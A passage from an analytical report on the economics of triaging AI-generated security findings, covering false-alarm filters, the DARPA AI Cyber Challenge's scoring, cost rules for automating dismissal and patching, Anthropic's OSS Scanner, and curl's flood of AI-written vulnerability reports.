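| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 | 46% |

The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b produced the most precise list of alerts but missed more than a fifth of the real flaws. GPT-5 missed none, though the test had only 23 real flaws, so its true miss rate could still be above 10%. Iranmanesh and colleagues labelled the alerts by comparing them with a published fix, so an alert about a different real flaw would have counted as false.

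Gemini 2.5 Pro had been one of the two best models on the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of small Java web programs, some vulnerable and some harmless lookalikes. A good result on such programs is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on real projects.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used the same benchmark to compare three agent programs, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each run with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5. Four static analysers had together flagged 1,303 of the benchmark's 1,325 harmless programs, or 98.3%. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cut that share to 6.3%, while a plain prompt to the same model cut it to 23.0%.

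The same combination also dismissed 314 of 1,411 vulnerable programs, or 22%. The losses depended almost entirely on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor's text runs as code in another visitor's browser) | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie without its secure setting | 50% |
| Trust boundary violation (mixing trusted and untrusted data) | 77% |
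| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

For the first three, the agent can trace the data and see whether an attacker controls it. The other four depend on a standard that isn't in the code, such as which encryption methods are still acceptable. Xiong and Zhang found that the agent may treat these alerts as advice on good practice rather than as vulnerabilities. Some rejections by curl's maintainers rest on a similar judgement, but the maintainers are applying their own project's policy, and the agent had none.

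Written rules for judging alerts may help. With ZeroFalse's rules for each type of flaw, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept high scores on weak encryption, although several other models scored near zero. Red Hat tried to derive such rules by having a language model find recurring patterns in about 8,000 findings, roughly 80% of which its analysts had already judged to be false positives. Adding the patterns improved its filter by about 10% on common measures, and by less for stronger models. Red Hat doesn't report how many real flaws the filter drops.

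Xiong and Zhang also ran the agents on 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects. Their headline result there is that agents identified up to 93.3% of the false alarms. That figure comes from OpenHands with GPT-5, which finished 48 of the 50 alerts:

| Model in OpenHands | False alarms dropped | Real flaws lost | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 | 63% |
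| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 | 50% |

The filter with the best headline figure dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. Its strength was only 5 because it readily dismissed both real and false alerts. One researcher labelled nearly all 50 alerts, so a few labels may be wrong, but not enough to close a gap that large.

The agents did much better on a third set, 50 alerts in C and C++ projects whose fixes came 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. SWE-agent with that model filtered out 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed 1 of 28 real flaws. A plain prompt caught only 8 of the false alarms, even when Xiong and Zhang supplied the exact files that the agent had opened. The agent's advantage therefore came from reading in steps and using each file to decide what to check next, not from having more code to read. The agent cost about 15 cents per alert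 on the OWASP programs, far more than Tencent's hybrid but far less than a person's time.

### A filter that shares the detector's mistakes

Rule-based tools raised all the alerts in these studies. CodeQL flags a path it can't rule out, and a model that reads the code can often identify why the path is impossible. An AI auditor's false alarms are harder to filter because a model has already read the code and classified the flaw as real. A second call to the same model may repeat the misreading because the training and the code are the same.

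On the imaginary project's list, a filter that keeps 86% of the flaws and drops 95% of the false alarms leaves 10 false alarms and raises precision to 58%. If the filter makes the same mistake that caused three in ten of the false alarms, it lets all of those through. Even if it still drops 95% of the rest, 67 false alarms remain and precision is 17%.

The three in ten figure is an assumption, because none of these studies tested a filter on alerts from its own model. Indirect evidence points to shared mistakes. Claude models reported the same non-existent SQL injection in all 25 of Tal and colleagues' scans. Xiong and Zhang found 59 false alarms that both OpenHands and SWE-agent failed to dismiss. Both agents seem to have been using Claude Sonnet 4, in which case only about 12 would have overlapped if their errors were unrelated.

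Some of that overlap surely comes from alerts that are hard for any reader. CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube are unrelated tools, yet all three flagged the same 710 harmless programs in the same benchmark. Using a different model as the filter should still help, because models differ a lot in which alerts they dismiss. GPT-5 on its own dismissed 1.7% of the false alerts about weak encryption, while DeepSeek Chat in Aider dismissed all of them. A filter that dismisses every such alert may also dismiss real ones, and Xiong and Zhang measured that loss only for Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent.

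### Scoring proof in the AI Cyber Challenge

A reproducer doesn't depend on a model's output, as a filter's result does. Many programs don't fail visibly on their own, so testers build them with sanitizers, which are tools that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory or breaks some other rule.

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, built its AI Cyber Challenge around this kind of evidence. The competition ran from 2023 to 2025 and asked teams to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. Each team had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for model credits.

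To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash, hang or trigger a sanitizer through a harness, a small program that feeds input to one part of the project. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, explain that the organisers set the points by how much developer time each kind of submission would save or waste:

- a reproducer earned up to 2 points
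- a working patch earned up to 6 points
- a correct verdict on a static-analysis report earned up to 1 point
- a bundle linking the submissions for one flaw earned up to 7 points, or lost up to 7 if a link was wrong.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report, give the score for each task as

score = AM × (reproducers + patches + verdicts + bundles)

Lateness reduced the points for everything except bundles. According to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), another finalist's report, a submission's points shrank steadily from full value at the start of the task to half at the deadline. AM is the accuracy multiplier. If r is the share of a team's submissions on the task that were correct, the penalties that Zhang and colleagues quote fit

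AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its points for the task. At 50% it lost 6%, at 40% it lost 13%, and at 10% it would have lost about two thirds.

This rule penalizes wrong guesses only lightly. Suppose a team has earned 8 points on a task with one reproducer and one patch, both correct, and is considering a doubtful second patch. If the patch is right, the team gains 6 points. If it is wrong, r falls to two thirds and the team loses 0.1 points. Leaving aside bundles and lateness, the guess raises the team's expected score if its chance of being right is above 1.6%. After two wrong submissions, the threshold is about 8%. These break-even precisions are close to the imaginary project's 1.9% and much lower than a maintainer who spends a working day on each report could accept.

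| Team | Correct submissions | Points lost to the multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 91% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 89% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 44% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 95% | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 89% | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 43% | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Without the multiplier's penalty for wrong submissions, Theori would have come second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. Most of its errors came in bursts on a few tasks. Across the whole competition, though, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability rather than accuracy, since several systems broke down partway through. Trail of Bits and Theori both stalled around the time of a task whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk.

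Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found another 83 in important software by March 2026, under a follow-up prize.

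One part of the final compared proof with judgement. The organisers sent out 13 static-analysis reports, 8 real and 5 false, and asked teams for verdicts. Three teams relied mainly on matching a report to a reproducer they already had. Together they gave 16 verdicts, 14 of them right, and left most reports unanswered. Two teams that relied on a model's judgement answered all 13 reports and got 10 and 9 right. The teams that waited for a reproducer couldn't reject any false reports, because failing to trigger a flaw doesn't show that it is absent.

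### What a reproducer leaves open

Some real flaws are hard to trigger. In a laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary fuzzing triggered 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java, partly because Java programs often expect elaborately structured input. Six of the seven language-model systems triggered between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, often by writing input that satisfied a complicated file format. All the systems failed to trigger the same two flaws in curl, which sat behind several steps of encryption or encoding.

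The check can also reject a valid reproducer. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded the proof. The organisers ran inputs 100 times. Another flaw, in a video decoder, showed up only under a sanitizer for arithmetic errors, and only Trail of Bits handled it correctly.

If the imaginary project kept only alerts with a reproducer, it would miss more flaws than with a good filter. Suppose its system could trigger 68% of the real flaws, the share of planted ones that Team Atlanta found, and that 1% of the false alarms got through. The list would contain about 11 real flaws and 2 false alarms, a precision of 84%, and would miss 5 flaws. A filter as strong as Tencent's would leave about 14 real flaws and 10 false alarms. A team can use both by reading the alerts with reproducers first and then the others that pass the filter.

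Neither method works well for flaws that don't make the program misbehave. Weak hashing never causes a crash, and a page that shows one customer another's records may be running exactly as written. Sanitizers can catch some other kinds of flaws, such as the command injection among the planted Java flaws. But to detect a missing permission check, somebody first has to write down who may see what. The flaws that SWE-agent dismissed most often, such as weak encryption, are also among the hardest to prove by running the program.

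A reproducer also doesn't show that the behaviour matters for security, as curl's 45 reports in November illustrated. The competition avoided this question by planting the flaws and counting any qualifying crash or hang. The number of reproducers doesn't show how many flaws there are either. Lacrosse's system submitted more than 1,200 for a single planted flaw.

Finally, a reproducer is a weak test of a repair. Zhang and colleagues had two agents, one of them Claude Code, write patches for the planted flaws. They kept patches that compiled, stopped the reproducer and passed the project's tests, then had two experts read them. The experts found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) were wrong, as were 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%). Some stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of passes without fixing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges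 of pictures. Team Atlanta calls a patch that stops the reproducer only "likely correct", because code that catches every error would stop it too.

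## When triage can run without people

A team could automate at least four steps of triage: ranking alerts, dismissing some of them, reporting others to someone else, and applying fixes. Without human review, wrongly dismissing an alert and installing a bad patch have very different costs. A tool can be accurate enough for one step but not for another, so no single precision figure justifies automating all four.

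Ranking mistakes do the least harm. If somebody eventually reads the whole list, the team just finds a badly ranked flaw late. But if the team reads 40 of the imaginary project's 216 alerts and stops, ranking an alert 41st has the same effect as dismissing it. A wrongly dismissed alert leaves the flaw in the code, and nobody learns of the mistake until someone else finds it. A wrong report wastes the time of the maintainer who reads it, and a wrong fix can break a working program or open a new security hole.

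### Two rules

Let q be the chance that an alert is real, c the cost of having a person review it, L the loss from missing a real flaw, and W the cost of acting on a false alert. Suppose for now that the person always reaches the right verdict.

If the team dismisses the alert unread, it loses L with probability q. A look would prevent that loss and costs c. Dismissing without review is therefore cheaper when

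q·L < c, or q < c / L

If the team accepts the alert unread, it pays W with probability 1 − q. Accepting without review is cheaper when

(1 − q)·W < c, or 1 − q < c / W

The first rule is the break-even calculation again, with L in place of V. The second depends on what happens to the alert afterwards, so reporting and fixing have different limits. With the imaginary project's half-hour look at $37.50, the limits are:

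| Step | Mistake | Cost of the mistake | Highest tolerable share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing | A vulnerability stays in the code | $2,000 | 1.9% of dismissed alerts |
| Reporting | A maintainer loses a working day | $600 | 6.25% of reports |
| Applying a fix | The patch opens a new vulnerability | $2,000 | 1.9% of fixes |
| Applying a fix | The patch causes an incident | $40,000 | 0.09% of fixes |

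Under the first two rows, a team that reports its findings to maintainers would drop alerts with less than a 1.9% chance of being real, send on those above 93.75% unread, and read everything in between. Reading an alert is most valuable when its chance of being real is about 23%, where dropping it and sending it on unread would each cost about $460 on average. Reviewers with limited time should start with alerts near that level and let the near-certain ones be handled automatically.

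The limits rise with the cost of a look, so a team whose hours are already full should dismiss more alerts unread.

### The Tencent filter

In Du and colleagues' test at Tencent, the DeepSeek-R1 version of the filter raised precision from 24% across all alerts to 84% among those it kept. The first rule concerns the 326 alerts it dropped, of which 15 were real bugs, a miss share of 4.6%. The imaginary project's limit is 1.9%, so a team with its costs should read the dropped alerts. Reading them would cost about $12,200 and recover $30,000 worth of bugs. To pass, the filter could lose at most 5 of the 105 real bugs. The versions with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 also fail, with miss shares of 7.5% and 4.0%.

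The miss share depends on the list as well as on the filter. With p for the precision before filtering, k for the share of real flaws kept and d for the share of false alarms dropped,

miss share = p·(1 − k) / (p·(1 − k) + (1 − p)·d)

The same filter gives these results on lists of different quality:

| List | Precision before | Precision after | Miss share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's 433 alerts | 24% | 84% | 4.6% |
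| Tencent's alerts if only 10% are real | 10% | 65% | 1.6% |
| The imaginary project's 216 alerts | 7.4% | 57% | 1.2% |

Trusting the filter loses money on the cleanest list and saves money on the other two, even though its output looks worse there. It discards one real flaw in seven on every list, but on a noisy list it removes many more false alarms for each flaw lost. On the hypothetical project, it would drop 192 alerts containing about 2.3 real flaws. Reading those alerts would cost $7,200 and the flaws are worth $4,600, so the project would save about $2,600 by trusting the filter. This assumes that the filter works as well on noisier lists as on the tested one.

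The result for Tencent's list also depends on the assumption that a missed bug costs $2,000. Many of these bugs in advertising software may have had no effect on security. The filter passes if missed bugs cost less than about $815 on average.

An average over all alerts can hide some that a team could safely dismiss. The rule applies to each alert, so a team can automate dismissal for some kinds of flaw and have people review the rest. That would suit an agent like the one in Xiong and Zhang's test, which was reliable on cross-site scripting but poor on weak hashing.

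### Critical flaws and the size of the sample

Doubling the loss from a missed flaw halves the acceptable share of real flaws among the alerts a filter discards. A flaw that would cost $37,500 if missed justifies a half-hour look even if it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. Few filters have been tested well enough to show a share that low, because the test has to examine the discarded alerts.

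The usual method is to draw dismissed alerts at random and have people read them carefully. If a share m of the dismissed alerts is real, the chance that n random ones are all false is (1 − m)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a clean sample shows with 95% confidence that the miss share is below m. The necessary sample is close to 3/m:

| Loss from one missed flaw | Highest tolerable miss share | Clean sample needed | Cost of reading it |
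|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 9.4% | 31 | $1,200 |
| $2,000 | 1.9% | about 160 | $6,000 |
| $37,500 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | $112,000 |
| $1 million | 0.004% | about 80,000 | $3 million |

The last column is always about three times the first because the sample size is about 3/m and the limit m is c/L, so reading the sample costs about 3L however long each alert takes. A team therefore spends about as much to show that its filter is safe as it would lose from three missed flaws, and it recovers that cost only if the filter handles enough alerts. A few hundred alerts may be enough for ordinary flaws, but critical ones require many thousands. A single project rarely has that many, while a company that scans hundreds of projects with one filter does.

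When the filter drops few alerts, the sample can be slightly smaller, because each alert read leaves one fewer unchecked. Of the 192 alerts the filter would drop on the imaginary project, it is enough to read 101 and find them all clean. That is still more than half of the alerts the filter was supposed to save the team from reading.

Requiring a sample with no misses can also reject an acceptable filter. A filter with a true miss share of 1.2% satisfies the 1.9% limit, but it would get through 160 alerts without a miss only about 15% of the time. A team can allow for this by planning a larger sample. About 250 alerts with one real flaw among them would support the same conclusion, as would about 330 with two. The team has to fix the sample size beforehand, because someone who keeps adding alerts until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad filter.

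Testing the filter on known flaws takes fewer readings. On Tencent's list, meeting the 1.9% limit means losing fewer than 5.7% of the real bugs, which a filter could have shown by keeping 52 out of 52 known flaws. But results on known flaws tend to overstate a tool's performance, and the team would have to estimate the list's precision separately. Whichever method it uses, the team has to repeat the test when the model changes or the filter is used on a different kind of code.

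### When the reviewers are wrong

Both rules assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If they recognise only a share h of the real flaws they review, each review saves less on average, and the limit for dismissing an alert unread rises to c/(h·L). In a test by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancers were about as rare as real flaws are among dismissed alerts. If h is 70%, the imaginary project's limit rises from 1.9% to 2.7%. The Tencent filter would still fail, because it would pass only if reviewers missed at least about 59% of the real bugs among the alerts it dropped.

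Reviewer errors also distort the sample. Reviewers who miss 30% of real flaws would make a filter look better than it is, and the clean sample has to grow from about 160 to about 230 to compensate. If reviewers instead wrongly confirm one false alert in 50, a perfect filter appears to have a miss share of 2% and fails. Ordinary reading isn't accurate enough to test a limit of 0.1%, so the team needs a second reader or a reproducer for every alert that a reviewer calls real.

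Professional reviewers of AI findings also make mistakes, though it is hard to say how many. Anthropic warns that the outside firms behind its 94.2% figure may have marked some findings true or false in error. In the test by Paina and colleagues, the human grader and the panel of AI judges disagreed on 7% of the findings that both had decided. At least one of them was wrong in each disagreement, and 7% is several times the share of misses that the sample has to detect.

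It helps to hide the filter's verdicts from the reviewers. If they know that the filter rejected every alert in a batch, they will expect to find nothing, so the team should mix the sample with alerts that the filter kept.

### Judging severity

L isn't the same for every alert, so a system that dismisses alerts by itself also has to estimate severity. If it mistakes a $40,000 flaw for a $2,000 one, it will apply a limit of 1.9% instead of 0.09%. A system that rates everything too high will pass too many alerts to people, which wastes their time but loses no flaws.

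The four models tested in *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) mostly made the second mistake. For each of 384 published vulnerabilities, they answered the questions in SSVC, a framework from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Carnegie Mellon University. The questions are whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much harm it could do to the organisation's mission or to people. A decision tree turns the answers into one of four actions, in increasing urgency: "Track" (watch without acting yet), "Track*", "Attend" and "Act" (repair the flaw at once).

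Each model assessed each vulnerability three times for every combination of twelve prompt styles and three imaginary organisations (a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre), for a total of 165,888 queries. The models did best at judging whether attackers were using the flaw, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of up to 0.79. They did worst at judging the harm to mission and people, scoring at most 0.43. CISA's reference data has no answers to that question, so the team supplied its own for each imaginary organisation.

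The resulting actions barely matched the reference. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For the power plant, the four models scored between 0.06 and 0.10. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the right action about 22,200 times and a too-urgent one about 11,900 times. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek R1 were more often too urgent than right. Gemini scored near zero despite being right so often because most of the reference answers are "Track", so a model that leans towards "Track" is often right by chance.

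DeepSeek R1 did better on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, reaching the level usually called "fair". A model that rates most flaws one step too high can still put them in roughly the right order, so its output could help reviewers decide what to read first, but not what to drop.

These were cheap models that nobody would now choose for the job, and they saw only published records of the flaws, without the code or a real organisation to protect. Newer models with access to the code do much better, but they also tend to overrate severity. In the Glasswing figures for May 2026, reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of Claude's high and critical findings at that severity. The reviewers saw only those findings, so they couldn't tell how often Claude rates a serious flaw too low, which is the more important error for automatic dismissal.

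### Reports that no person has read

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sent curl its 45 reports, automates the third step, reporting. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 8 October 2026) explains that the company did this because people had reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidates.

A project joins by submitting a file with the address of its code, a contact and build instructions. Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer. Its models then scan the code on machines without internet access, and further agents check the findings. The maintainers receive the remaining findings by email, with a reproducer, an explanation and, where possible, a suggested patch. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that nine projects had joined by 10 October, including Bitcoin Core and Homebrew. The terms make the maintainers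 responsible for checking every report and patch.

Several parts of the design lower W, the cost of a wrong report. A reproducer lets an engineer test the claim right away. In Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation calls a report with a real exploit attached "basically job done". Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity, which could prevent some of the threat-model mistakes described earlier. The usual 90-day period before publication starts only if Anthropic later validates the finding and tells the project, so nobody has to drop other work for an unchecked claim. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* also limits the service to established projects with a critical role in security, and recommends it to those that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

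Without a deadline, however, a real finding can get lost in a long list. Cornelißen points out that nobody follows up on such a finding, and the software's users aren't told about it. If the maintainers never open the report, the effect is the same as dismissing it. The second rule doesn't count that loss because it assumes that somebody acts on every report.

Before the launch, penetration testers who normally check Anthropic's findings examined 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. The findings came from 48 projects. The testers found that 85 met the bar for an ordinary report, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and 1 was wrong.

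One of the 97 findings was wrong, or 1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 5.6%. The true range is probably somewhat wider, because the findings came from only 48 projects and those from the same project can share a mistake. Even the 5.6% upper bound is below the 6.25% that the second rule allows when a wrong report takes a maintainer a working day. If duplicates also count as mistakes, the share is 12 in 97, or 12.4%, with an interval of roughly 7% to 20%. Sending the reports unread is then worthwhile only if each wrong or duplicate report takes the maintainer less than about four hours.

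Despite its good result, the check covered only the two highest severities, and the people who judged the findings work for Anthropic. It also covered only findings that the scanner had kept, so it provides evidence for the second rule but not the first. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how many real flaws the checking agents discarded.

Two projects show what the lower severities may look like. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, whom Cornelißen quotes, counted 74 reports, of which 72 were valid and five became CVEs. Curl's 45 reports included five confirmed vulnerabilities, and as with wolfSSL, most were true and few led to a CVE number. Four of curl's reports (9%) described no bug, which is above the 6.25% limit, though with so few reports the true share could be from about 2% to 21%.

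The share of wrong reports doesn't capture the whole burden on curl's maintainers. Stenberg turned the email into separate public issues over several days to ease the team's load, and he complains that AI-written reports are always too long. He writes that, because the findings were so minor, it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if this continues. If curl left, any serious flaw the scanner later found in it would have to wait for a human reviewer at Anthropic, as flaws in every project outside the service do.

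There is still a good case for skipping the review. The outside firms rejected only 5.8% of the findings they checked, so it takes about 17 reviews to spare a maintainer one invalid report. Those rejections save labour overall only if a firm's check takes less than a seventeenth of the labour of a maintainer's. That is unlikely, because the firms reproduce each problem and write it up. However, their work also makes the reports on the other 94% clearer, which may save maintainers more time than the rejections do.

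The calculation changes if the recipient wants only vulnerabilities. By that standard, 40 of the 45 reports curl received were wasted, and screening would be worthwhile even if it cost most of what the maintainers spend. But the screener would have to know curl's policy as well as the maintainers do. A model given that policy in writing might manage this, and projects can test it inexpensively through the guidance they can now give the scanner.

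### Fixes still wait for a person

Anthropic's products automate part of the triage of findings but leave the approval of patches to people. *Claude Security is now in public beta* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's commercial scanner runs a series of automatic checks on each finding before an analyst sees it, and gives every finding a confidence rating. Analysts can also dismiss findings with a written reason for later reviewers. For patches, the page for Anthropic's *Claude Security* says that "Nothing ships without your approval." In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that a person must also approve every patch from a scan with the company's Mythos model before anyone installs it.

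Experts who read Claude Code's patches for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws found that more than a third were wrong. At that rate, applying patches unread saves money only where a bad patch costs less than about $100. Of 45 reports to curl, one (2.2%) came with a harmful patch. At $2,000 per harmful patch, the expected loss is $44 per report, slightly more than the $37.50 a review costs. The loss per patch is probably higher, because only some of the 45 reports included one, but the review probably costs more too, because it has to cover the patch as well as the claim.

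## Who pays for checking reports

The rule for sending reports unread, 1 − q < c/W, counts the working day a maintainer loses on a false report as the sender's loss. In practice the sender rarely bears that loss. Someone who asks a language model for flaws in an open-source project and forwards the answer spends a few minutes and perhaps a few dollars, and the maintainers do the rest of the work.

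Suppose sending an AI-written report costs its author $5 in time and model fees. Until early 2026, curl paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. Even at the lowest reward, sending a report pays on average if it has more than a 1% chance of being right.

The calculation is different for the people who read the reports. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report took three or four members of the security team 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work, or $112 to $900 at the imaginary project's wage. If a flaw is worth $2,000, reading reports is worth the expense only when precision is above 5.6% on the lowest estimate and 45% on the highest. A report with a 3% chance of being right is therefore still worth sending,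 but the project loses money on average by reading it.

In the first half of 2025, about 5% of the reports to curl were genuine vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours checking reports for each genuine vulnerability, which would cost at least $2,250. The average reward over the whole life of the bounty was about $1,100. Some team members had only three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could take up all of that time.

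### From invented reports to real ones

According to LeadDev, Stenberg counted two "AI slop" (low-quality, AI-generated) reports in 2023, six in 2024 and 37 in 2025. One from May 2025 described an attack on HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol, with setup instructions and debugger output. The debugger output was fake, and the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl.

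The maintainers tried simple deterrents first. They asked reporters on a form whether they had used AI, and people answered honestly for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming reporters helped a little.

In *Daniel's week* (20 December 2025), Stenberg counted twelve submissions in one week on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. The curl team confirmed none of them, although some good reports arrived by email. In January 2026, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the rewards would stop, and the programme closed on 1 February. According to the new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

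At the same time, curl began taking reports on GitHub instead of HackerOne, and the number of reports fell sharply. But on GitHub the team couldn't publish reports marked as invalid, or label slop to count it. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) therefore announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. He wasn't sure whether the end of rewards or the move to GitHub had caused the drop.

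The reports came back in March. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, that volume was about double the 2025 rate, and that the team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities. Better models probably explain more of the change than the end of the bounty does. Maintainers of at least 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Wireshark, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and they are unlikely to have all just closed a bounty.

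| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI slop | about two a week in spring 2024 | about one in six |
| First half of 2025 | about two a week | about 5% |
| One week in December 2025 | 12 on HackerOne | none |
| March and April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 |

The number of reports kept rising through the spring. On 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to *Daniel's week* (18 May 2026). By 26 May, the average was more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*).

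The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, except from customers with paid support contracts (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). At the May rate, about 30 reports should have accumulated by the time curl reopened on 3 August, but *Daniel's week* (8 August 2026) records only seven in the first week. Some reporters may have lost interest, leaving any real flaws they had found unfixed. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

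Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues, while high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Stenberg says the flood of reports is the only reason for the change. The team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions below high severity, so nearly all of the work is now done in public.

### Why better reports did not end the overload

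The maintainers became busier between mid-2025 and spring 2026, even though the precision of reports tripled. Better precision had seemed the obvious remedy when most reports were slop.

For every report, maintainers verify the claim and judge its importance. For a confirmed vulnerability, they also write or repair a patch, find out which version introduced the flaw, write an advisory and discuss all of it with the reporter. Assessment accounts for most of the "hours to days" that Stenberg estimates for each report, because the fix is usually quick. If the average is one working day, seven reports a week take 56 hours, more than the 50 or so hours a week that Stenberg typically works on curl, late nights included. In the first half of 2025, two reports a week took between 3 and 24 hours.

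The checking time per real vulnerability has probably not risen since 2025. At one working day per report and a confirmation rate of 15.5%, maintainers spend about 52 hours for each real vulnerability, towards the lower end of the 2025 range of 30 to 240 hours. At $75 an hour, that costs $3,900, or one cent for every 77,000 of curl's thirty billion installations. Curl's users therefore benefit more from each hour of checking than they did in 2025, if the estimates are roughly right, but the maintainers have to work many more hours.

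Accurate reports also lead to further reports. Stenberg describes researchers who feed each newly announced fix to their models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair. Several people also run the same tools on the same code and send duplicate reports, which they can't avoid while the earlier reports are private. The October change should reduce duplicates, since anyone can now search the open issues before sending a report.

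curl can't ignore the flood of reports, even though open-source licences typically come with no guarantees. Some maintainers sell support contracts that include secure releases, and the project would risk its reputation if it stopped fixing real flaws.

### How typical curl is

The best recent numbers on other projects cover pull requests (proposed code changes), not security reports. In the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* (October 2026), 59% of maintainers reported growing contributions. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, or 31% in large projects. Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, adds that 64% of maintainers of large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. In projects with more than 50 contributors, burnout had replaced code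 quality as the main concern.

The 25% figure is the impression of the survey's 234 respondents, not a count. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that three in four maintainers use AI tools to help vet incoming submissions. This reduces the work of reading them, but about a quarter of maintainers have no check in place for AI-assisted code.

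*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. These became more common in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Submitters disclosed using AI in 14% of cases, which fits curl's experience with its form. Maintainers typically closed the pull requests within three days, most often without giving a reason. A maintainer can safely be that brief about an unwanted feature, but a security report dismissed at a glance may describe a real vulnerability.

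Curl therefore has a different problem from many of the survey's respondents, who are still dealing with junk. Curl is flooded with mostly accurate vulnerability reports, and Stenberg says the project hasn't seen the same flood in ordinary issues or pull requests.

Projects without a bounty get bad security reports too. At Stenberg's talk in February 2026, an audience member said that reports to a project that had never offered a bounty had risen by 600%. RedMonk reported that a developer on another project complained in January of getting seven security advisories in one day, none of which made sense for the software. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that many senders want something other than money. Some want credit for a CVE number, and Stenberg thinks many believe they are helping.

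### What a bounty rewards

Companies that pay for bug reports were already receiving many invalid ones before language models. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, cite a figure of 34.5% for submissions to Bugcrowd's public programmes between January 2013 and June 2015. For HackerOne, they cite 54% before the company introduced rules against invalid reports and about 25% afterwards. These percentages can't be compared with curl's, because each platform may count real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities differently.

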